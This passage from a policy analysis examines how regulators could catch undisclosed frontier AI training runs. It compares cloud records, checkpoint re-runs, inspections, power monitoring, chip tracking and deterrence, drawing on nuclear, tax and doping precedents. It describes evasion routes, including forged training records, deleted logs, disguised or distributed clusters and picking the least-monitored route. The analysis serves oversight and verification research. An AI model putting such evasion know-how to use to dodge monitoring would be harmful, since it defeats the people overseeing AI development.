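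| Scheduler logs, which record the jobs assigned to each chip | One job used 10,500 chips for 100 days | Which model the job produced, and whether anyone edited the logs |
| Saved checkpoints, copies of the model made during training | The model's size and how far training had progressed | Whether the company trained it further elsewhere |
| Staff testimony and messages | Who knew about the run, and when | The exact amount of computation |
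| A partial re-run | The recorded training really produces these weights | Whether the company trained other models |

The invoices would come close to proving the amount of computation. A run of 25 million H100 hours would use less than 10^25 FLOP only if utilisation was below about 11%, which would be extremely wasteful. But the invoices wouldn't prove that all of the computation went into one model.

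A checkpoint would help settle that. Developers usually save the number of completed training steps with the weights. If a checkpoint comes from step one million and the settings file specifies 15 million tokens per step, the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Investigators could then work out how much computation the run had used without guessing the utilisation, and compare the result with the invoices and the scheduler log.

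Testimony and internal messages can show whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and when the company learned that its model would pass the threshold. A message in which an engineer warned managers about the 10^25 threshold before training began would be strong evidence on both points.

### Re-running part of the training

A dishonest company could give investigators false logs. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a company's account by repeating parts of the training:

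1. Each AI chip occasionally saves a short digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on, in a record that its owner can't alter.
2. The developer keeps a "training transcript" for every model, with the data, code, settings and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their records.
4. The developer has to match each fingerprint to a model in its transcripts.
5. Inspectors start from a saved checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training and check that they arrive at the next checkpoint.

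An undisclosed run would leave fingerprints that don't match any declared model. If a company used 29,000 of its 200,000 chips for such a run, a check of 20 chips would therefore have a 95% chance of exposing it. With only a chip registry, the same check would miss the run.

Repeating parts of the training would be fairly cheap. If the developer in the European example had saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, each stretch between them would cost about $50,000 to repeat. If a tenth of the stretches were false, checking 29 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, for about $1.5 million. A false record covering only 1% of the training would cost far more to find.

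Researchers have since built parts of this system, but only for small models. Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested ways to check which data a model learned from, including some that avoid repeating the training, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A more basic problem is that different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest re-run may not produce identical weights. Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh solved this for three types of Nvidia GPU in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). Their largest language model had 117 million parameters, and the model in the European example is about 3,400 times larger.

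Cryptographic proofs could in principle let a developer prove that it trained a model correctly without revealing the data or weights. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), but the system took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, a million steps would take more than 28 years.

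It is also unclear how well these checks would withstand a determined cheat. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), by Congyu Fang and colleagues, showed that a cheat could forge training records that pass an earlier type of re-run check, using little computation. Nobody appears to have deployed chips with the protected records that Shavit's plan requires.

Without those records, a re-run can confirm only the training that a developer has declared. Suppose a developer paid for 70 million H100 hours, and inspectors confirm that its declared model needed 25 million. The other 45 million hours would be enough for 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, though the gap could have an innocent explanation.

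### Short-notice inspections

Inspectors who arrive with little warning may find records that a company would otherwise remove. Arms-control treaties have used such visits for decades. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice before entering the country and named the site only after they arrived. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol allows access with 24 hours' notice, or two hours in some cases when inspectors are already at the site.

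North Korea's nuclear programme is a precedent for checking a declaration against physical evidence. In 1992, the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency indicated several operations, so the declaration was false, but the agency couldn't tell from them how much plutonium North Korea had made. It asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

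An AI inspection could have the same problem, proving that a discrepancy exists without measuring the activity that caused it. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors at a developer could interview staff, audit documents and training transcripts, and possibly review code. They think inspectors at a data centre would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect an unauthorised run. A day's notice would be too short to remove 10,500 chips discreetly, but someone could delete the logs in minutes. Investigators should therefore secure the cloud provider's copies before contacting the suspect.

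The European Commission can search company premises without warning in cartel cases, but the AI Act doesn't appear to give it the same power over developers of general-purpose models. New York's penalties for failing to register are civil, so investigators there would struggle to get a criminal search warrant on that basis alone.

### Foreign companies, secrets, staff and fines

A foreign developer may ignore a request. The AI Act requires most providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, but a company that hasn't notified the Commission of its model may not have appointed one either. The Commission's strongest threat is to remove the model from the European market. This would hurt a company that sells access to a chatbot much more than one that has released its model's weights for anyone to download. American states have even less reach abroad and may also face opposition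 from the federal government. President Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

Trade secrets are easier to deal with. The EU regulation requires outside experts to keep them confidential and lets the Commission redact documents or show them only to named advisers. But confidentiality can still keep evidence from another authority that needs it. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

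Brussels and New York both have few people for this work. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). New York's attorney general was still hiring for the new unit in November. In an open letter that month, civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers noted that the Act's most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation.

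The possible fines vary widely by jurisdiction. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $300 million, twice the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run. In New York, the penalty for failing to register would reach $365,000 after a year, and the attorney general's maximum for a first violation would be $1 million, the same as California's. That $1 million is 0.01% of the company's revenue and less than the $1.5 million it would cost to repeat 29 stretches of the training.

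## How likely each kind of evader is to be caught

A fine deters a company only if the company thinks it might be caught. Nobody has measured how often regulators would discover undisclosed training runs, so any estimate has to combine what each detection method can do with how well inspectors in other fields have caught violators.

### Combining two signals

Suppose that 1,000 buildings could hold a covert AI cluster and that one of them does. An analyst tests each building, perhaps by searching satellite images for cooling equipment, and the test has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. It would probably flag the building with the cluster, but it would also flag about ten others, so a flagged building would have only about an 8% chance of holding the cluster.

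The analyst then runs a second, equally accurate test on the flagged sites, perhaps using electricity records. If the two tests err for unrelated reasons, the second clears 99% of the innocent sites that the first flagged, and a site that fails both is 89% likely to be guilty. However, the detection rate falls to 81%, because a guilty site must now fail both tests to be caught.

An analyst who instead investigated every site that failed either test would find the guilty one 99% of the time, but would also have to check about 20 innocent sites. That may be worthwhile if a check means one phone call, but not if it means a search.

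*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors with ambiguous evidence should first ask for clarification, then investigate the particular site or organisation, and only then demand more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, they could demand that the operator switch off the cluster while they investigate.

Shortening the list of candidates can help as much as adding a test. Parshall estimates that only about fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity to hide a 32-megawatt cluster behind their own consumption. If one of those fifty were hiding a cluster, a site flagged by the first test would have a 65% chance of being the one, even without a second test.

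### When signals fail together

The jump from 8% to 89% depends on the tests being independent, which they seldom are in practice. Satellite images and electricity records, which Koopmanschap and Barten call independent, detect the same thing, because chips turn electricity into heat that cooling equipment then removes. A cold store also has large cooling units and draws power day and night, so both methods could easily flag it.

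| Innocent sites flagged by the first test that also fail the second | Chance that a site failing both is guilty |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent tests) | 89% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 14% |

The tests may also miss the same covert sites, because a smaller cluster needs less cooling and less power, which makes it harder to find by either method. Two tests that each catch half of all covert sites would together catch 75% of them if the tests were independent, but only 50% if both missed the same sites.

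A chip seller's records and an employee's tip make a better pair of sources, because a building's size or cooling has little effect on either. Even these can fail together if one organisation controls both the seller and the employees. A government running a secret project, for example, could order the chip importer to falsify its records and threaten the engineers with prison.

### Known chips and hidden ones

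Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: monitoring the chips inspectors know about, tracking new chips into monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They then ask which task becomes impossible first as the computation needed for a violation falls.

Finding hidden chips is the first method to fail for smaller operations. It fails below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, even if nobody is disguising the site, because smaller data centres look like ordinary buildings. Monitoring known chips still works at that scale because inspectors watch each chip individually, and tracking new chips still works because so few companies can make them.

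This ranking assumes powers that no AI regulator has today. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips, with tamper-proof cameras and the right to shut a site down. Governments would halt production at any chip factory that inspectors couldn't track. The ranking therefore shows which evaders would still be hard to catch under a strict treaty. Under current laws, an extra run on a registered developer's own chips may be as hard to detect as a hidden site.

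The ranking may also be too pessimistic about catching small sites in countries whose utilities cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten think a load of 100 kilowatts would go unnoticed among millions of commercial customers. Parshall found that very few commercial buildings use that much power steadily around the clock, which makes such a load much easier to pick out. But a foreign government can refuse to hand over the meter readings.

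*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more optimistic. It proposes six layers of verification, each meant to be able to detect every type of violation by itself:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that read the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

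If each layer independently caught half of all violations, the six together would catch about 98%. The paper calls the layers "largely independent", but three of them rely heavily on people being willing to talk or unable to keep a secret. If those three each succeed half the time, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. If all three fail at the same organisations, because everyone there is loyal or frightened, the chance is only 50%. The other three need equipment and methods that are still largely undeveloped, and the paper predicts that violators will be able to evade them until research has advanced considerably.

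According to the same paper, a rational violator will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection. Suppose inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting an undisclosed run on known chips but only a 40% chance of detecting one on hidden chips. A violator with access to both would use the hidden chips, so the chance of catching it would be 40%. According to both papers, one badly covered route can make the rest of the system much less useful.

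The papers differ on how to find hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit mainly on what buildings and power use reveal. The six-layer scheme relies on tracking chips from the factory, on hardware that blocks forbidden work, and on insiders, with satellite images, public information and inspections of suspect sites as supplements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favours tracking chips over looking for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many sites act as one. This approach is stronger for chips not yet made, but it does much less about the millions already sold. For those, Koopmanschap and Barten's pessimism seems justified.

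The six-layer scheme covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, while Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites with as few as 100 chips. The six-layer scheme therefore covers a 10^25 FLOP run on 2,900 H100s, but such a run is well below the 10,000-chip limit for finding hidden sites.

### Training spread over many small sites

Rahman finds in simulations that a developer could exceed the European and American thresholds by spreading training across clusters too small for proposed registration rules to cover, though this would cost more than training in one place.

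That finding extrapolates a long way from actual experiments. Rahman models a type of training run whose largest published example used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold. The main efficiency estimates come from experiments that trained at most 16 copies of a model side by side, and the simulations apply those estimates to up to 250 times as many copies. The loss of efficiency could also harm the finished model more or less than estimated. Rahman considers the basic conclusion robust but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

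Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run so far at about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. It also cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise in secret.

An evader would also get a worse model for the money. In Rahman's simulation, a distributed run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model only about as good as one trained normally with a fifth of that computation. The legal threshold is based on the number of operations rather than the model's quality, so the developer would take on the full legal risk for much less benefit.

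Rahman rates six countermeasures. The ratings are judgements and don't come from tests.

| Countermeasure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Registration limits that also count a cluster's memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
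| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. A registry is especially useful against distributed runs because they need more chips than ordinary ones. Limiting internet speeds would slow an evader but would also restrict millions of ordinary customers. Traffic monitoring comes last because most internet traffic is encrypted and a distributed run would generate no more traffic than many households do.

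Rahman also assumes that small sites would not be detected by their heat or electricity use. Parshall's later work contradicts this for sites with their own meter, and it is better evidence because it uses real data on American buildings. Detecting sites behind a larger customer's meter would still require in-person inspections.

Parshall's inspection figures partly depend on Rahman's simulator, so they share its uncertainties. If distributed training works worse than the simulator predicts, an evader would need more sites and inspectors would find one in fewer visits. The reverse is true if it works better.

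### Secret nuclear programmes

Nuclear inspectors have looked for secret state projects for decades, and they have missed large ones. The table lists five that eventually became known.

| Country | What inspectors missed | For how long | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment, partly at a site that inspectors visited | About 9 years, to 1991 | Inspections after the Gulf War, helped by a defector |
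| Iran | Work on enrichment, including a plant at Natanz | About 17 years, to 2002 | An exiled opposition group |
| Libya | Enrichment equipment and undeclared nuclear material | About 20 years, to 2003 | Western intelligence, then Libya's own admission |
| Syria | A building that was very likely a reactor | About 6 years, to 2007 | Israeli and American intelligence |
| North Korea | An enrichment plant with about 2,000 centrifuges | About 18 months, to 2010 | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists |

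Routine inspections of declared sites revealed none of the five. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own work. The table can't give a detection rate because it omits programmes that are still secret. It probably also overstates how long some of the five went unnoticed, because intelligence agencies may have known about them for years before the public did.

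AI projects differ from nuclear ones in ways that mostly help the evader. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Reportable runs are easier to detect than the small experiments Scher also considers, because they need thousands of chips. Inspectors also can't sample a building for traces of model training, as they can for uranium or plutonium. But almost all advanced AI chips come from a few companies, which gives investigators a better starting point than they had with many nuclear suppliers.

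Time is the biggest difference. The shortest case in the table lasted about 18 months, while a large training run may take 100 days. Rahman calculates that at the current pace of progress, a developer gains nothing from a run longer than about four and a half months, because somebody who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. If intelligence agencies took as long to find a state's AI project as they took to find Syria's reactor, they would find it several generations of models too late.

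The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that under a strict AI agreement, China could divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without leaving unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and that the United States enforces its policies competently. A reader's comment on the group's *additional research for plan a* (2026) quotes the estimate.

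Out of a world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. The low end could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in under five months, and the high end could complete nearly ten such runs in 100 days. The group's members disagreed about covert projects and remain very uncertain. The estimate assumes much stronger controls than exist now, so a state could presumably hide more today.

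### Tax returns with and without a second source

Tax authorities know much more about ordinary evasion because they audit people at random. The US Internal Revenue Service estimated that Americans misreported 1% of their income in 2014–2016 when an employer reported it and withheld the tax. The figure was 6% when a third party reported substantial information but no tax was withheld, 15% with some reporting, and 55% with little or none.

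An experiment in Denmark suggests that any difference in honesty isn't the main reason wage earners evade less tax than people who run their own businesses. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority on randomised audits of more than 40,000 people. Evasion was close to zero for income reported by a third party and roughly 40% for income that people reported themselves.

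If a law required it, cloud providers could report large customers that rent chips to the regulator, much as employers report wages to the tax authority. A developer that owns its chips is more like a self-employed builder paid in cash, with no cloud provider to report it. The comparison strongly supports third-party reporting, which deters cheating as well as exposing it.

The percentages themselves don't apply to AI training runs, because they measure the share of income that people misreported, while a developer either declares a run or doesn't. Tax authorities also receive millions of returns and can learn from their mistakes. An AI regulator might oversee only a few dozen developers, and random audits of so few would reveal very little about how common evasion is.

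### Doping tests and anonymous surveys

In sport, researchers have compared official tests with what athletes admit in private. For *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), Rolf Ulrich, Harrison Pope and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 athletes at two competitions in 2011. Each athlete answered either a harmless question or one about doping, depending on a birthday. Nobody else could tell which question an athlete had answered, but the researchers could estimate the overall share of dopers from the number of yes answers.

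| Competition | Positive tests | Estimated share who had doped in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| World Championships in Athletics | 0.5% | 44% |
| Pan-Arab Games | 3.6% | 57% |

The gap arises partly because a test covers days or weeks, while the survey covered a year. Some athletes may also have misunderstood the instructions or answered carelessly. In *Hidden Figures* (2022), Andrea Petróczi and colleagues reanalysed the same events and reached much lower estimates, though still well above the share of positive tests.

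Athletes know roughly how the tests work and can plan around them, as a developer could with a known power detector. So a regulator that ran such tests and found nothing would learn little about how many developers were cheating. The actual rates in sport can't be applied to AI, because doping is cheap and one athlete can do it almost alone, whereas a reportable run costs millions of dollars and involves many people.

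Russia's doping programme is a closer parallel to a state AI project, because officials controlled the laboratory that tested the athletes. A government that controlled both an AI cluster and its meters could deceive inspectors in much the same way. The doping scheme became known largely through insiders, including the laboratory's former head, Grigory Rodchenkov. An investigation for the World Anti-Doping Agency concluded that more than 1,000 athletes had been involved or had benefited between 2011 and 2015.

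An anonymous survey of AI company staff, using the same method, might show whether undisclosed runs are common, but it wouldn't identify the companies. Nobody seems to have tried one.

### When evasion pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way of thinking about deterrence in 1968. For someone who cares only about the expected result, breaking the law pays if:

expected gain > chance of capture × penalty

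To catch an evader, a regulator must suspect the run and then prove the violation. If it has a 50% chance of suspecting the run and a 40% chance of then proving the violation, the chance of catching the evader is 20%.

Suppose a listed company with $10 billion in revenue could save $20 million in testing, paperwork and delay by not notifying the European Commission of a model. The maximum fine is $300 million, so staying silent saves money on average only if the chance of being caught is below about 7%. If the scandal also took 1%, or $1 billion, off a market value of $100 billion, the break-even chance would fall to 1.5%. The American state fines are too small to matter much. With a $1 million penalty and no other loss, the company would come out $19 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught.

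Actively hiding a training run makes even less sense for such a company. In small-scale tests, the more effective ways of hiding training from a power meter would have added at least $130 million to the cost of a $140 million run, far more than the $20 million saved. A listed company is therefore more likely to break the rules through a mistake or a convenient reading of the law, neither of which costs anything to hide.

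A start-up has less to lose. If it has no revenue, its maximum European fine is €15 million, about a tenth of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run. An order to withdraw the model would hurt more, but only if the start-up was selling it in Europe.

Today's AI laws rely on fines against companies. Personal penalties might deter people whom those fines don't. Scher guesses that criminalizing certain AI research worldwide would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

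A government may gain from a secret AI project even if it is certain to be caught. Suppose it values the model at $50 billion and expects discovery to bring sanctions costing $20 billion. The project is still worthwhile as long as discovery comes after the model is finished.

If discovery stops the project before the government gets any benefit, the condition becomes:

(1 − chance of capture) × gain > chance of capture × penalty

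With the same figures, the project is now worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 71%. Finding a state project early may therefore matter more than threatening it with heavier sanctions. The nuclear record gives little reason to expect a 71% chance of discovery within 100 days.

### Evaders by scale

The chances in the table are judgements based on regulators' current powers. "Practice" means investigators have found real cases, "experiment" means laboratory tests and simulations, and "argument" means untested reasoning and calculations.

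| Evader and scale | Methods that reach it | Chance of discovery | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible unregistered developer, well above the threshold | Product launches, app-store checks, public registers | Very high | Practice, from China's search for unfiled AI services |
| Visible unregistered developer, near the threshold | The same, then company documents and cloud invoices | Very high for the company, uncertain for the violation | Practice for finding the company, argument for proving the computation |
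| Registered developer, extra run on rented chips | Cloud records, insiders | Moderate if a regulator asks the provider, otherwise low | Argument for cloud records, practice in other industries for insiders |
| Registered developer, extra run on its own chips | Insiders, power and chip measurements | Low without an insider | Practice in other industries for insiders, experiment for measurements |
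| Private covert project, one site of about 40 megawatts | Satellite images, permits, chip sales, insiders | High if undisguised, uncertain if disguised | Practice for undisguised sites, argument for disguised ones |
| Private covert project, one site of about 4 megawatts | Electricity records, chip sales, insiders | Low to moderate | Practice for cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines, argument for AI |
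| Private covert project, many small sites | Electricity records, chip registry, random inspections, insiders | Low now, possibly high with treaty powers | Argument, partly based on simulations |
| State project, any size | Intelligence agencies, chip tracking, defectors | Fair over several years, low within 100 days | Practice for nuclear programmes, argument for AI |
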